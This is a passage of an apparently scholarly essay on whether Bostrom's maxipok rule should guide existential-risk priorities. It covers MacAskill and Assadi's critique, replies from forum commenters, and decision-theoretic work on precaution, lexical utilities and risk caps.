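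A more sophisticated version of the argument is that people soon run out of ways to benefit from spending more on themselves, but can always do more good with more money. Suppose someone gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves and 0.001 × y from spending y on doing good. With 1,000 units of wealth, they spend everything on themselves. With a million, they still spend only 1,000 on themselves and give away the other 99.9%. So as people become immensely rich, they might use most of the universe's resources to do good, even if their desire to do so is weak.

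But the same is true of any desire that money never satisfies. If this person also gets 0.002 units of satisfaction from every unit spent on temples to a favored god, they will spend nothing on doing good, because they always get twice as much satisfaction from temples. MacAskill and Assadi mention temples, along with desires to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. Competition for status has a similar effect. Each person may stop wanting more once they are the richest, but if everyone wants to be the richest, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

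A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum (2026), gives a narrower reason to expect convergence. The commenter argues that people who want to do whatever is right, without having already decided what that is, should come to agree as they share their evidence, while people who simply want to help chickens, or to help cows, have no such reason to agree. This is a good point about the first group, but it doesn't show how much of the future they will control, or that they will agree on the truth.

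If value has a fairly low upper limit, most surviving civilizations might come close to it. In one imagined future, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, in a world without war or environmental destruction. Many people would say that this future has at least a large part of the value of the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that a gamble with a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would not be better than having this one for certain.

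The limit has to fall within a narrow range for this to support Dichotomy. Suppose total well-being so far is 1 unit, and surviving futures could bring the total to anything between 10 and 1,000. Let value be tanh(total ÷ 5), which rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1. The present total then has a value of about 0.20 and every surviving future has a value between 0.96 and 1, so Dichotomy roughly holds. Dividing by 500 instead spreads the surviving futures between 0.02 and 0.96. Dividing by 0.5 gives the present total a value of 0.96 already, so survival can add little.

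An upper limit also has the strange consequence that how much good an action does today depends on how happy people were in ancient societies, or how happy aliens are, because their happiness affects how close the universe is to the limit. If the universe already contains vast amounts of well-being, humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. The curve is almost a straight line over that small range, so doubling the well-being humanity adds almost exactly doubles its value, and futures no longer bunch together near a maximum. MacAskill and Assadi also argue from their Infernotopia case that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, so bad futures could be spread over a huge range instead of clustering near zero.

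**The best uses of resources are far better than the rest.** MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule of energy. Suppose valorium is more than a thousand times as valuable as nearly everything else people are likely to make. Then the future of a civilization that doesn't make it is worth almost nothing compared with the extremely good future of one that does.

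The comparison should be between the best uses of resources and the other uses that future people would be likely to choose. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that isn't enough to support the objection, because people can deliberately produce rare arrangements, as General Motors does when it makes cars.

The evidence about how much better the best possible experiences could be is weak and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sensations of light, sound and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure works similarly. Most people also seem unwilling to give up ten years as good as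 the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience and a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years, which suggests they do not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than those moments.

But human preferences may be a poor guide, since evolution did not shape people to be as happy as possible. An animal can die within minutes and lose any further chance of reproducing, while nothing that quick can improve its chances by as much. That may explain why intense pain is easier to produce than intense joy, and other kinds of minds might not have this limitation. The issue is even harder to judge if things other than pleasure matter, such as satisfying preferences or appreciating beauty. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best uses are so much better than the rest, but they think Dichotomy is doubtful even if the best uses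 are that much better.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Their main reason is that different groups may divide the universe's resources. If some groups produced valorium and others didn't, the future could be worth anything from almost nothing to nearly the maximum, depending on the share each group controlled.

Suppose the best use of all resources, producing valorium, is worth 100 and every other use is worth 0.1. If groups that produce valorium control 30% of resources, the future is worth about 30. Raising their share to 31% adds about 1. If P(OK) is 0.80, this change has a trajectory impact of about 0.8. Raising P(OK) by one percentage point has an existential impact of only about 0.3, because a surviving future is worth about 30. The worse we expect surviving futures to be, the less valuable it is to make survival more likely, and the more room there is to improve them.

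A commenter on the forum thinks division could support Dichotomy instead. If there are thousands of independent groups, good and bad results will average out, and nearly every surviving future will have about the same total value. The arithmetic is right, since with 10,000 equal groups that each have a 30% chance of producing valorium, the total will almost always be between 29 and 31. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can change the value that the totals cluster around. If a decision before space settlement raised every group's chance from 30% to 35%, the totals would cluster around 35 instead of 30. The reply therefore works only if such decisions are impossible or very hard to influence, as the commenter suspects.

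MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that people should be uncertain about how value is distributed across possible futures. If some plausible theories put futures in two clusters of value and others spread them out, averaging over the theories will give a substantial probability to futures of intermediate value.

MacAskill and Assadi recognize that this argument is too quick, because if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, those theories might dominate the calculation even if they are improbable. Testing this requires a way to compare amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers do not agree on one. None of the methods they consider makes the best futures better if value has a low upper limit than if it has no limit. Some methods do make the best futures better if valorium is a thousand times as good as other things. But then a theory on which it is a hundred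 thousand times as good should count for even more, and one on which it is ten billion times as good should count for more still. Unless people become skeptical very quickly as the numbers rise, the most extreme theories determine every decision, which MacAskill and Assadi take as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Uncertainty also weakens their own example. Suppose that if Dichotomy is true, a strong world government does no lasting harm, because civilization still ends up close to the best form. If Dichotomy is false, the government makes the future 5% worse. If the same amount is at stake either way, the expected loss from forming the government is 5% multiplied by the probability that Dichotomy is false, while the benefit is still 1%. Forming it is therefore better in expectation if that probability is below 20%. Beckstead was right to ask for high confidence, but how high depends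 on the size of the harm. If the government would make the future 50% worse, forming it would require more than 98% confidence in Dichotomy.

### Whether anything but catastrophe lasts

Maxipok might instead be right because only an existential catastrophe has permanent effects. The effects of world wars, dictatorships and changes in values might all fade over millions of years. If so, a 5% loss "at all future times" could never happen.

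MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence skepticism and point out that it would not justify maxipok anyway. If dictatorships always pass, extinction is the only thing to prevent. The view would therefore support a narrower rule of maximizing the chance that some civilization originating with humans survives. An AI that killed all humans could carry on such a civilization, so this rule would give little reason to work on AI safety.

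They also think persistence skepticism is false, because civilization may soon enter a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They consider this "lock-in" at least as likely this century as extinction, and they describe two ways it could happen.

One way someone could keep a form of government in place indefinitely is by controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything humans can. People die and change their minds, and their successors may want different things. But an AGI enforcing a constitution could store exact copies of itself in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed.

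The other is the settlement of space. A group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, because targets are hard to hit from light-years away and defenders can put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy what the attacker wants. If so, the first group to claim a star system might keep it forever, and its values and way of governing might last as long.

Temporary events could then have permanent effects by influencing who is in charge when lock-in happens. A dictator who takes power for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, and if AGI arrives within those twenty years, the dictatorship might never end.

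The mechanisms are plausible, but they don't guarantee permanence. One forum commenter notes that an AGI would keep learning, and new evidence might change how it interprets its instructions. Other readers of Beckstead's post thought that far more capable descendants would correct any flaw they disliked, and that a flaw they could never correct would already be an existential catastrophe. But people don't always correct flaws they can see. An example from that discussion is a constitution that treats some classes of people unfairly and can be changed only by a large majority that never forms, which would leave society permanently worse but not ruined. Beckstead also observed that if values shift, later generations may not see such a flaw as a problem.

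### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi recommend widening the focus from existential risk to "grand challenges", their term for events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Most serious existential risks qualify, since lowering the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point has roughly that effect. The legal rights of conscious computer programs, the rules for claiming other star systems and the design of a world government might also qualify.

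They suggest delaying lock-in, for example by making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, or by temporarily banning claims to territory in space. They also suggest making lock-in better when it comes, by spreading power among many countries and companies, encouraging moral reflection beforehand, and keeping would-be dictators away from the design of lasting institutions.

Their list also includes slower development of AGI, because it would give humanity more time to think. So the quality of surviving futures can also be a reason to favor a pause. If a pause led to wiser decisions and raised the value of the future in state 3 from 90 to 100, the expected value of pausing would be 81 instead of 73.5, and maxipok would not count that benefit either. A treaty that lapses unless governments renew it could make a permanent pause less likely and limit the power of the agencies that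 enforce it.

### Replies from the forum

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier written with Ord about existential hope, questions whether MacAskill and Assadi are criticizing the right claim. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he argues that maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes no sense to call it false. A heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, and its value depends on how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people might use. He distinguishes maxipok from "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone trying to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. That claim can be false, and he has argued against it.

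Bostrom's words support both readings. He called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, but in the abstract of the same paper he says that reducing existential risk through it can serve as a "strongly action-guiding principle for utilitarian concerns". Cotton-Barratt accepts that Bostrom sometimes seems to favor the strong version, and that MacAskill and Assadi's full paper openly replaces the original rule with a more precise claim.

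His more important complaint is that one counterexample is not enough to discard a heuristic. People would need practical guidance on finding something better, and evidence that following that guidance would do more good. MacAskill and Assadi list projects but don't show that people who pursued them would achieve more than people who followed maxipok. This gap matters because changes to values and institutions are hard to predict, and subtle attempts to improve the future may make it worse. Still, people can use maxipok better if they know that it is least reliable when the options are about equally safe and one of them would have large, lasting effects on how people live.

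Cotton-Barratt also thinks maxipok doesn't need the strict form of Dichotomy, which he finds implausible. He suggests the weaker claim that most things that could be locked in, and would predictably move us away from the best futures, would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. These would then count as existential catastrophes, and people who followed maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

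Suppose nine out of ten harmful lock-ins destroy 95% of the future's value and the tenth destroys 30%. The nine drastic ones account for about 97% of the expected loss, so maxipok ignores only about 3%. On this view, Strong World Government is possible but unusual. Cotton-Barratt allows for exceptions, including a universe split equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

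The weaker claim is easier to believe than strict Dichotomy, and it may be enough for a rule of thumb. But nobody has shown that lock-ins are distributed in this way, and the dictator example suggests that they could fall anywhere. The weaker claim also doesn't answer Beckstead's point about effort. If the milder lock-ins were 50 times easier to prevent, working on them could still be better even if they caused only 3% of the loss.

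Another commenter defends maxipok as something people can agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that would end the world. They are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. Someone who wants to make better values permanent may therefore be tempted to impose their own view before others can object.

This is a strong practical reason to put extinction first. It is a weaker reason to prioritize the other existential catastrophes maxipok covers, because people who disagree about values will also disagree about which surviving futures are flawed realizations. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals also do not require agreement about values. Rival governments could all support a treaty that expires unless they renew it, since each would keep the chance to argue for its own view later.

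A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's newsletter objects to both sides that we do not know how to lower existential risk. Slowing AI might lower it, but so might pressing ahead and solving the safety problem before less careful people build a dangerous system. This is no reason to focus on improving the future's quality instead, because that also requires predicting which of the two approaches would help.

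### Sole priority and tie-breaker

MacAskill and Assadi direct their objection at altruists who treat existential risk as their only priority. But someone who uses maxipok only to break ties under maximin doesn't claim that lowering existential risk is the best use of everyone's resources, or that their choice has the highest expected value. An example in which that choice has a lower expected value than another therefore doesn't contradict them.

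They also already accept maximin, which ignores how good the better futures are. If bioterrorism is the only catastrophe humanity faces in Strong World Government, the worst case is 0 without the government and 95 with it. Maximin therefore favors forming the government, even if the risk of extinction is one in a trillion. If some other catastrophe is possible either way, the worst cases tie, and maxipok favors the government. Leximin does too, because the government removes one of the two states worth 0. Someone who dislikes the result in this case should therefore object to maximin before objecting to the tie-breaker.

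In the revised AI example, however, the problem comes from the tie-breaker. Building now leads to 0, 40 or 90, and pausing to 0, 30 or 50. Leximin, minimax regret and expected value all favor building, while only maxipok favors pausing. Even someone who never calculates averages might hesitate to give up a 75% chance of a future worth 90 for an option that yields at most 50.

Maxipok may also settle far more decisions than the word "tie-breaker" suggests, since maximin always ties if every option could end in an equally bad catastrophe. Ignoring how good the surviving futures are could then do more harm than it does when an altruist makes existential risk their sole priority. An altruist who neglects the quality of the future leaves others free to work on it, but a government that chooses between building and pausing decides for everyone.

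The objection is therefore a weaker criticism of what users of the tie-breaker claim, but it is almost as strong a reason not to rely on the tie-breaker. It is weakest when the options differ greatly in risk and only slightly in how good the resulting futures are. But users can tell that this is so only by assessing how good those futures are, which already means weighing benefits against safety.

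## How much priority the probability of catastrophe should get

Maxipok gives strict priority to avoiding catastrophe, so no benefit, however large, can make up for a higher probability of it. Most theoretical work on this kind of priority concerns the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law that, roughly, calls for measures against grave threats even when the science is uncertain. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published two theorems against using the principle to make decisions, and one version he criticized is almost the same as maxipok.

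### When two options are equally risky

Under the rule in Peterson's first theorem, the chooser should prefer whichever of two options is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and be indifferent between them if both are equally likely to have one. Peterson calls any outcome worse than some cut-off "fatal", so the term covers existential catastrophe.

Peterson proved that this rule conflicts with a few mild conditions on rational choice. The important one, which he calls covariance, is that an option gets better if a bad outcome becomes less likely and everything else stays the same. Two options with invented numbers show the conflict:

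| | Catastrophe (0) | Poor but acceptable future (30) | Flourishing future (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Option B | 1% | 90% | 9% |

The rule requires the chooser to be indifferent, because both options have a 1% risk of catastrophe. Covariance requires the chooser to prefer A, which is much less likely to lead to the poor future. Nobody can do both, and hardly anyone would want to be indifferent here.

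Peterson's proof also assumes that the chooser can rank all the options and never prefers one that is no better in any state. Stewart shows that the conflict remains without these assumptions, and even if the chooser cannot compare every pair of outcomes in value or every pair of events in probability. He asks only which options are acceptable in a choice between two, and proves that these conditions are inconsistent:

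- Precaution: an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe. If both are equally likely to, both are acceptable.
- Covariance: suppose an option is more likely to lead to the worse of two outcomes than to the better one. Exchange the two, so that each occurs in the states where the other used to. In a choice between the original option and the changed one, only the changed one is acceptable.

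Stewart's proof swaps the probabilities of two catastrophes, one worse than the other. Suppose one option carries a 9% risk of vast suffering, the worse outcome, and a 1% risk of extinction, while another carries a 1% risk of vast suffering and a 9% risk of extinction. The total risk is 10% either way, so precaution permits both options, but covariance permits only the second.

The conflict comes entirely from the instruction to treat equally risky options alike, and adding a tie-breaker removes it. If the chooser takes the option with the highest expected value whenever the risks are equal, Option A wins by 83.7 to 35.1. This works in general, provided that the chooser has numbers for the probabilities and values. When a better outcome replaces a worse one and both are acceptable or both catastrophic, the risk stays the same and the changed option has the higher expected value. If only the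 worse outcome is catastrophic, the changed option is also safer. The expected values must include the catastrophes, or the tie-breaker would treat extinction and vast suffering alike.

Stewart accepts that a supporter of precaution could appeal to other considerations when risks are equal. Bostrom can appeal to them too, since maxipok is a rule of thumb and doesn't require anyone to be indifferent when it gives no answer. The first theorem is therefore a good reason to supplement maxipok but not to abandon it.

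### Peterson's second theorem

A tie-breaker makes no difference when one option is even slightly riskier than another. Peterson's second theorem covers such cases, and he restates it for non-specialists in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007). The theorem combines a version of precaution with three principles that he considers fundamental to rational choice. The first is that the chooser can rank all the options consistently. The second is that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The third, the Archimedean condition, is that chances of fatal and non-fatal outcomes can offset each other. For example, if a patient becomes more likely to get a fever instead of a headache, some reduction in the risk of death would exactly make up for it.

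Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, gives the example of an option with four possible results, each with a probability of 25%: a gain of 10, a gain of 5, a loss of 5 and a loss of 10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 lowers the option's average result by 0.5, and moving ten points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 raises it by the same amount.

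If the loss of 10 counts as fatal, the principles already conflict in this example. The Archimedean condition implies that the original and changed options can be equally good, but precaution implies that the changed option must be better, because its risk of a fatal outcome is 15% rather than 25%. Peterson's official version of precaution is weaker. It applies only when the fatal outcomes are equally bad, their probabilities are not negligible and one option is "sufficiently" more likely to be fatal. The principles are still inconsistent, and he concludes that precaution should be rejected.

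That conclusion doesn't follow for someone who doesn't accept the Archimedean condition. Boyer-Kassem objects that people distinguish fatal outcomes from others because they think no ordinary benefit can compensate for them, which the condition denies. In a later reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017), he says the theorem identifies where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis. People who accept precaution are inconsistent only with a principle they reject, and he thinks the choice between precaution and cost–benefit analysis depends on how people value different outcomes, not on whether they are rational.

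His other objections help maxipok less. One is that the theorem assumes a known list of possible outcomes, while precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. Before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer, nobody deciding whether to use these chemicals could have listed that outcome. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that his theorem only needs the likelihoods to have an order, whether or not the chooser knows it. Boyer-Kassem largely accepts this, though he still doubts that all outcomes are comparable in value. Someone who follows maxipok has to judge which option is more likely to end in catastrophe, so they cannot escape the theorem by saying that nobody can tell.

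Boyer-Kassem also points out that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, either of two repairs to a leaking nuclear plant could kill the repair team. If one repair kills them in a single state with a probability of 6%, and the other kills them in five states with a probability of 2% each, Peterson's version could favor the second, although its total risk is 10%. Maxipok avoids this mistake because it adds the probabilities.

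The theorem is still a problem for maxipok. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, suggests applying Peterson's version of precaution only where each option has a single fatal outcome. In those cases maxipok gives the same answer as Peterson's version, so it also conflicts with the Archimedean condition.

Stewart's generalization needs only one pair of options in which the riskier one is still acceptable to produce a contradiction, provided that it is sufficiently riskier and that no outcome is negligibly unlikely. Supporters of strict priority must therefore reject every such trade. Stefánsson gives an example of a trade that many people accept. They know that some scholars expect AI to create catastrophic risks, but they support AI research because it promises fewer traffic deaths, less pollution and more accurate medical diagnoses. They may be wrong, but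 strict priority implies that they would be wrong even if the benefits were a million times larger.

### A difference of one in a billion

Suppose one option has a 5% risk of catastrophe and leads to a future worth 30 if humanity survives. Another has a 5.0000001% risk and leads to a future worth 90. The risks differ by one in a billion. Maxipok favors the safer option, although its expected value is about 28.5 and the other's is about 85.5.

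From an impersonal outlook, reducing the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion could outweigh very large benefits to people alive today, since with 10¹⁶ future lives it is worth ten million lives in expectation. But benefits that last as long as humanity does can be worth more. If the chance of survival is 95%, making every surviving future better by slightly more than one part in a billion has a higher expected value than the extra safety. The size of the future makes no difference to this comparison, as Beckstead's argument about trajectory changes implies.

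Defenders of strict priority have nevertheless given it a respectable mathematical form. The philosophers Bartha and DesRoches proposed modeling precaution with lexical utilities, which rank options by one measure and turn to another only if the first is equal. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the model. Each outcome gets two scores:

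- u₁ is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not.
- u₂ is an ordinary measure of the outcome's other costs and benefits.

The chooser compares the expected values of u₁ first, and compares those of u₂ only if the first are equal. Since the expected value of u₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, this rule is maxipok with the expected value of u₂ as the tie-breaker. In the example of building AI or pausing, building scores −0.20 on u₁ and pausing scores −0.05, so the rule favors pausing without comparing u₂.

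The lexical utility model satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that even a terrible outcome is worth risking for some gain if its probability is low enough. People who drive across town for a better dinner accept a small risk of death, for example. Lexical utilities rule out such trades for catastrophes. The model still never produces cyclic preferences, provided that the chooser draws a sharp line between catastrophic and other outcomes and assigns each outcome a definite probability.

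Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, extended the model to several catastrophic risks at once. According to Stefánsson, we should minimize the expected number of catastrophes if they can occur together, but minimize the probability that any occurs if they are "terminal", meaning that nothing that happens afterward makes any difference. Suppose one option has a 10% chance of two catastrophes together and another has a 15% chance of one. The second option is better by expected number, which is 0.15 rather than 0.20. If the catastrophes are terminal, the first is better because it is less likely to lead to any catastrophe. Maxipok treats all existential catastrophes as terminal.

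The case for using lexical utilities is largely practical. Bartha and DesRoches argue that people facing high stakes often have to act without probabilities and values exact enough for standard decision theory. Steel and Bartha add that a lexical model may be a good enough approximation and may give better results than a method that demands precise numbers. These are reasonable defenses of a rule of thumb, and they are strongest when one option is clearly more dangerous. They don't justify letting a one-in-a-billion difference in the probability of catastrophe decide the choice, because estimates too rough for calculating expected value are also too rough to detect such a difference.

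Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) have since proposed a more general lexical model that includes ordinary expected utility as a special case. They also allow for ethical catastrophes. Their example is a rule that excluded men who have sex with men from donating blood, a precaution against HIV that may itself be discriminatory. With more than one kind of catastrophe, the chooser has to decide how to compare them, because giving catastrophe strict priority does not settle that.

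### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson accepts that lexical utilities may be useful in practice but argues that they face a trilemma when harm comes in degrees. In his example, a government must decide whether to order a lockdown during a pandemic. It regards some number *x* of additional intensive-care patients as catastrophic. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most *x* − 1, so the government prepares to keep the economy open. Then an unreliable expert predicts *x*. The government cannot give that prediction a probability of zero, so the possibility of one more patient means that no economic benefit could justify staying open.

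The government could avoid this by leaving the line vague, but its preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose each policy in a long series has one more patient and a larger economic gain than the one before. If no single patient clearly turns an acceptable number into a catastrophic one, every step looks like an improvement. Yet the final policy is clearly catastrophic and the first clearly isn't, so the first is better than the final one. If the government refuses to adopt any policy when a better one is available, it can't adopt any of them. The trilemma is therefore between extreme sensitivity to tiny differences, cycles and paralysis.

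How far this applies to maxipok depends on the kind of catastrophe. Stefánsson allows that extinction may be a natural threshold, because almost going extinct seems different in kind from actually doing so. A permanently flawed future has no such threshold. Where the line falls between values of 29 and 31 is largely arbitrary, but someone who gives strict priority to avoiding catastrophe must treat a small chance of crossing it as more important than any benefit on the acceptable side. Strict priority is therefore easier to defend for extinction than for existential catastrophes in general, though Stefánsson notes that even extinction might be a matter of degree if what counts is how many people ever live.

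### Reckless and timid theories

Strange results remain even without strict priority. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020), Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory can favor a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous payoff over any certain benefit. A timid theory sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large increase in the payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory may rank prospect A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

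In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks attractive, and the person takes them all. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting them. As expected, the person dies shortly afterwards.

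Maxipok is an extremely timid rule. If the person's death stands for existential catastrophe and each extra year of life stands for a better future without one, someone following maxipok would refuse the first trade even if it lowered the chance of success by only one in a billion. Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good a future can be, because the chooser takes every trade.

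A critic therefore can't dismiss maxipok just because it is timid, since avoiding timidity means accepting something else that is hard to believe. But some theories are much less timid than others. Suppose *y* years of happy life have a value of y ÷ (y + 1,000), which approaches 1 as *y* grows. Someone who maximizes expected value then takes six trades and stops, with a 99.4% chance of a million years. This theory is still timid, because it rejects the seventh trade however many years it offers, but the first six trades give up very little safety for a vast improvement. The paradox weakens the objection that strict priority is too timid, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to be as cautious as maxipok requires.

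### Ignoring small differences in risk

One way to soften the rule is to ignore small differences. Suppose a chooser disregards any difference in risk below half a percentage point and then takes the option with the larger benefit. If the difference is half a point or more, the safer option wins. Three options cause trouble:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0% | 50 |
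| Option B | 1.4% | 60 |
| Option C | 1.8% | 70 |

B beats A, because the difference of 0.4 points is too small to count and B has the larger benefit. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because a difference of 0.8 points is large enough to count, so every option loses to another. A chooser who would pay a small fee for each improvement could pay to move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, ending up with the original option and less money.

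In a 2018 paper, Stefánsson proves that this problem is general. If a chooser counts only sufficiently large differences in risk and accepts some trades between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, their preferences will not be transitive. The philosopher Daniel Steel had objected to Peterson's earlier proof on the grounds that people who can say only that there is "strong" or "minimal" evidence for a catastrophe cannot find a benefit that exactly offsets it. Stefánsson's proof improves on Peterson's by requiring only that some benefit be at least enough to compensate, which people can often judge without exact numbers.

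The chooser can avoid the cycle by comparing every option with the safest one. With all three available, A is the safest, B is within half a point of it and C is not, so the chooser rejects C and takes B for its larger benefit. But if A becomes unavailable, B is the safest and C is within half a point of it, so the chooser switches to C. Removing an option the chooser wasn't going to take has changed the choice. Economists usually treat this as a fault, because they expect an acceptable option to remain acceptable when the chooser has fewer alternatives.

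Fixed bands would also avoid this. If the chooser treats all risks from 1% up to 1.5% as equal, and likewise all those from 1.5% up to 2%, A and B tie on risk, C is riskier and B wins. The choice between B and C no longer depends on whether A is available. But the chooser must now prefer a risk of 1.499% to one of 1.501% whatever the options' other merits, so the extreme sensitivity to small differences returns at the edges of the bands.

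A chooser may end up with a margin without wanting one. If they cannot distinguish a 1.0% risk from a 1.4% risk but can distinguish 1.0% from 1.8%, using benefits to decide whenever the risks are too close to rank leads to the same cycle. A person could reasonably accept the risk of a cycle in a rule of thumb, since large differences are far outside the margin. With the 15-point difference between building and pausing, for example, the rule favors pausing, just as maxipok does.

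### Capping the risk

Another approach is to set a maximum acceptable risk and choose the best option that stays below it. Its origins are in finance. In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should put "safety first" by minimizing the probability that their return falls to some disastrous level *d* or below. He assumed that an investor might know only the average return *m* and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely returns vary. If *m* is above *d*, a general inequality guarantees that:

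P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ² ÷ (m − d)²

Investors can minimize this upper limit by maximizing (m − d) ÷ σ. Roy's aim has the same form as maxipok, with financial ruin in place of existential catastrophe. However, minimizing an upper limit on a probability does not always minimize the probability itself.

Suppose the disastrous level in the AI example is 0. Building has an average value of 69.5 and a standard deviation of about 36.4, so its Roy score is about 1.9. Pausing has an average value of 73.5 and a standard deviation of about 29.2, so its score is about 2.5. Roy's formula favors pausing because its score is higher. The formula's upper limits on the risk are 27% for building and 16% for pausing, compared with true risks of 20% and 5%.

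The formula can also give an option a lower score when one of its possible outcomes improves. If the future in state 3, where neither danger is real, were worth 900 instead of 90 after building, building's score would fall from about 1.9 to 1.75 because the standard deviation would increase. The risk of catastrophe would be the same. A follower of maxipok who can judge the risks directly should do that instead of using the formula.

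In 1955, the economist Lester Telser proposed limiting the probability of disaster instead of minimizing it. His rule is to choose the option with the highest average return among those whose probability of disaster is no more than a chosen limit, α. Applied to existential risk, this means choosing the option with the highest expected value among those whose probability of existential catastrophe is within that limit. Unlike maxipok, the rule allows people to accept more risk for more benefit, as long as the total risk does not exceed α.

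Under Telser's rule, the choice in the AI example depends on the cap on the probability of catastrophe. With a cap of 10%, only pausing qualifies. With a cap of 25%, both options qualify, so the rule selects the one with the higher expected value. That is pausing in the original example, but building if a pause would leave humanity in the stifling future worth 50 in state 3. With a cap of 1%, neither option qualifies, so the rule selects neither.

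Choosing the least risky option when none meets the risk cap would again give reducing risk strict priority, and would do so where the danger is greatest. An option with a 20% risk would then be chosen over one with a 20.0000001% risk, whatever their benefits. Most estimates of the risk from advanced AI are well above 1%, so a government that adopted a 1% cap might in practice be following maxipok.

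Caps also cause problems when risks accumulate. Stefánsson proves that a cap, combined with even limited trade-offs below it, can violate the attractive principle that one policy is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good in each separate part and the parts do not interact. Suppose a regulator with a 1% cap considers ten independent projects, each with a 0.3% risk of catastrophe and a large enough benefit to justify it. The regulator should accept each project on its own but reject all ten as a package, because their combined risk is about 3%.

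Stefánsson concludes that a regulator can't safely break a large decision into smaller ones. Someone deciding which farm chemicals to allow would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever submit. A fixed risk budget, which each approval partly uses up, would be more manageable. But the first applicants might use it up on mediocre projects before better ones are proposed.

### Trading safety against value

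The chooser could drop strict priority and instead give catastrophe a large negative value, −L, rather than 0. In the version of the AI example where a pause leads to a future worth 50 in state 3, building then scores 69.5 − 0.20L and pausing scores 43.5 − 0.05L, so pausing wins if L is above about 173. The chooser must decide whether catastrophe should count as nearly twice as far below zero as the best future in the example is above it. That judgment is hard, but it makes the disagreement explicit, and no margin or cap can reverse the answer.

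This method produces no cycles and doesn't let a one-in-a-billion difference in the probability of catastrophe outweigh everything else, but using it means giving up the idea that some risks are beyond compensation. It is ordinary expected value with a different number for catastrophe, so someone who already thinks catastrophe should be valued at 0 has no reason to use it except as a deliberate safety margin.

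Stewart suggests reversing the order, so that expected value comes before precaution. The chooser first applies Levi's rule to expected value, discarding any option that is not the best on at least one plausible probability assignment. They then apply a cautious rule to the remaining options, such as taking the one whose lowest expected value is highest. Precaution therefore decides only among options that a reasonable person could choose by maximizing expected value. The AI example has only one probability assignment, so the method reduces to maximizing expected value.

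The table compares the choices in the original example with those in the revised one, where pausing leads to a future worth 50 instead of 90 in state 3.

| Rule | Original example | Revised example |
|---|---|---|
| Maxipok or lexical utilities | Pause | Pause |
| Ignore differences below 0.5 points | Pause | Pause |
| Roy's formula | Pause | Pause |
| 1% cap | No answer | No answer |
| 10% cap | Pause | Pause |
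| 25% cap | Pause | Build |
| Catastrophe counts as −100 | Pause | Build |
| Catastrophe counts as −200 | Pause | Pause |
| Stewart's order | Pause | Build |

In the original example, every rule that gives an answer favors pausing, so it makes no practical difference how much priority the probability of catastrophe gets. In the revised example, the choice depends on that priority. Someone who favors pausing there has to think that lowering the probability of catastrophe by 15 percentage points is worth losing 26 units of expected value.

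### Aiming for good reflective governance

In a 2024 forum post, *Beyond Maxipok*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes changing the target instead of the priority it receives. He suggests aiming for good reflective governance, which means roughly that the people and institutions steering civilization think carefully and well about where it should go. Such a civilization would have strong reasons to protect itself from extinction and would be more likely to notice and correct flaws in its own values, so the target covers some of what maxipok leaves out. Under this target, a world government that made everyone safer by suppressing disagreement, as in Strong World Government, would look much less attractive.

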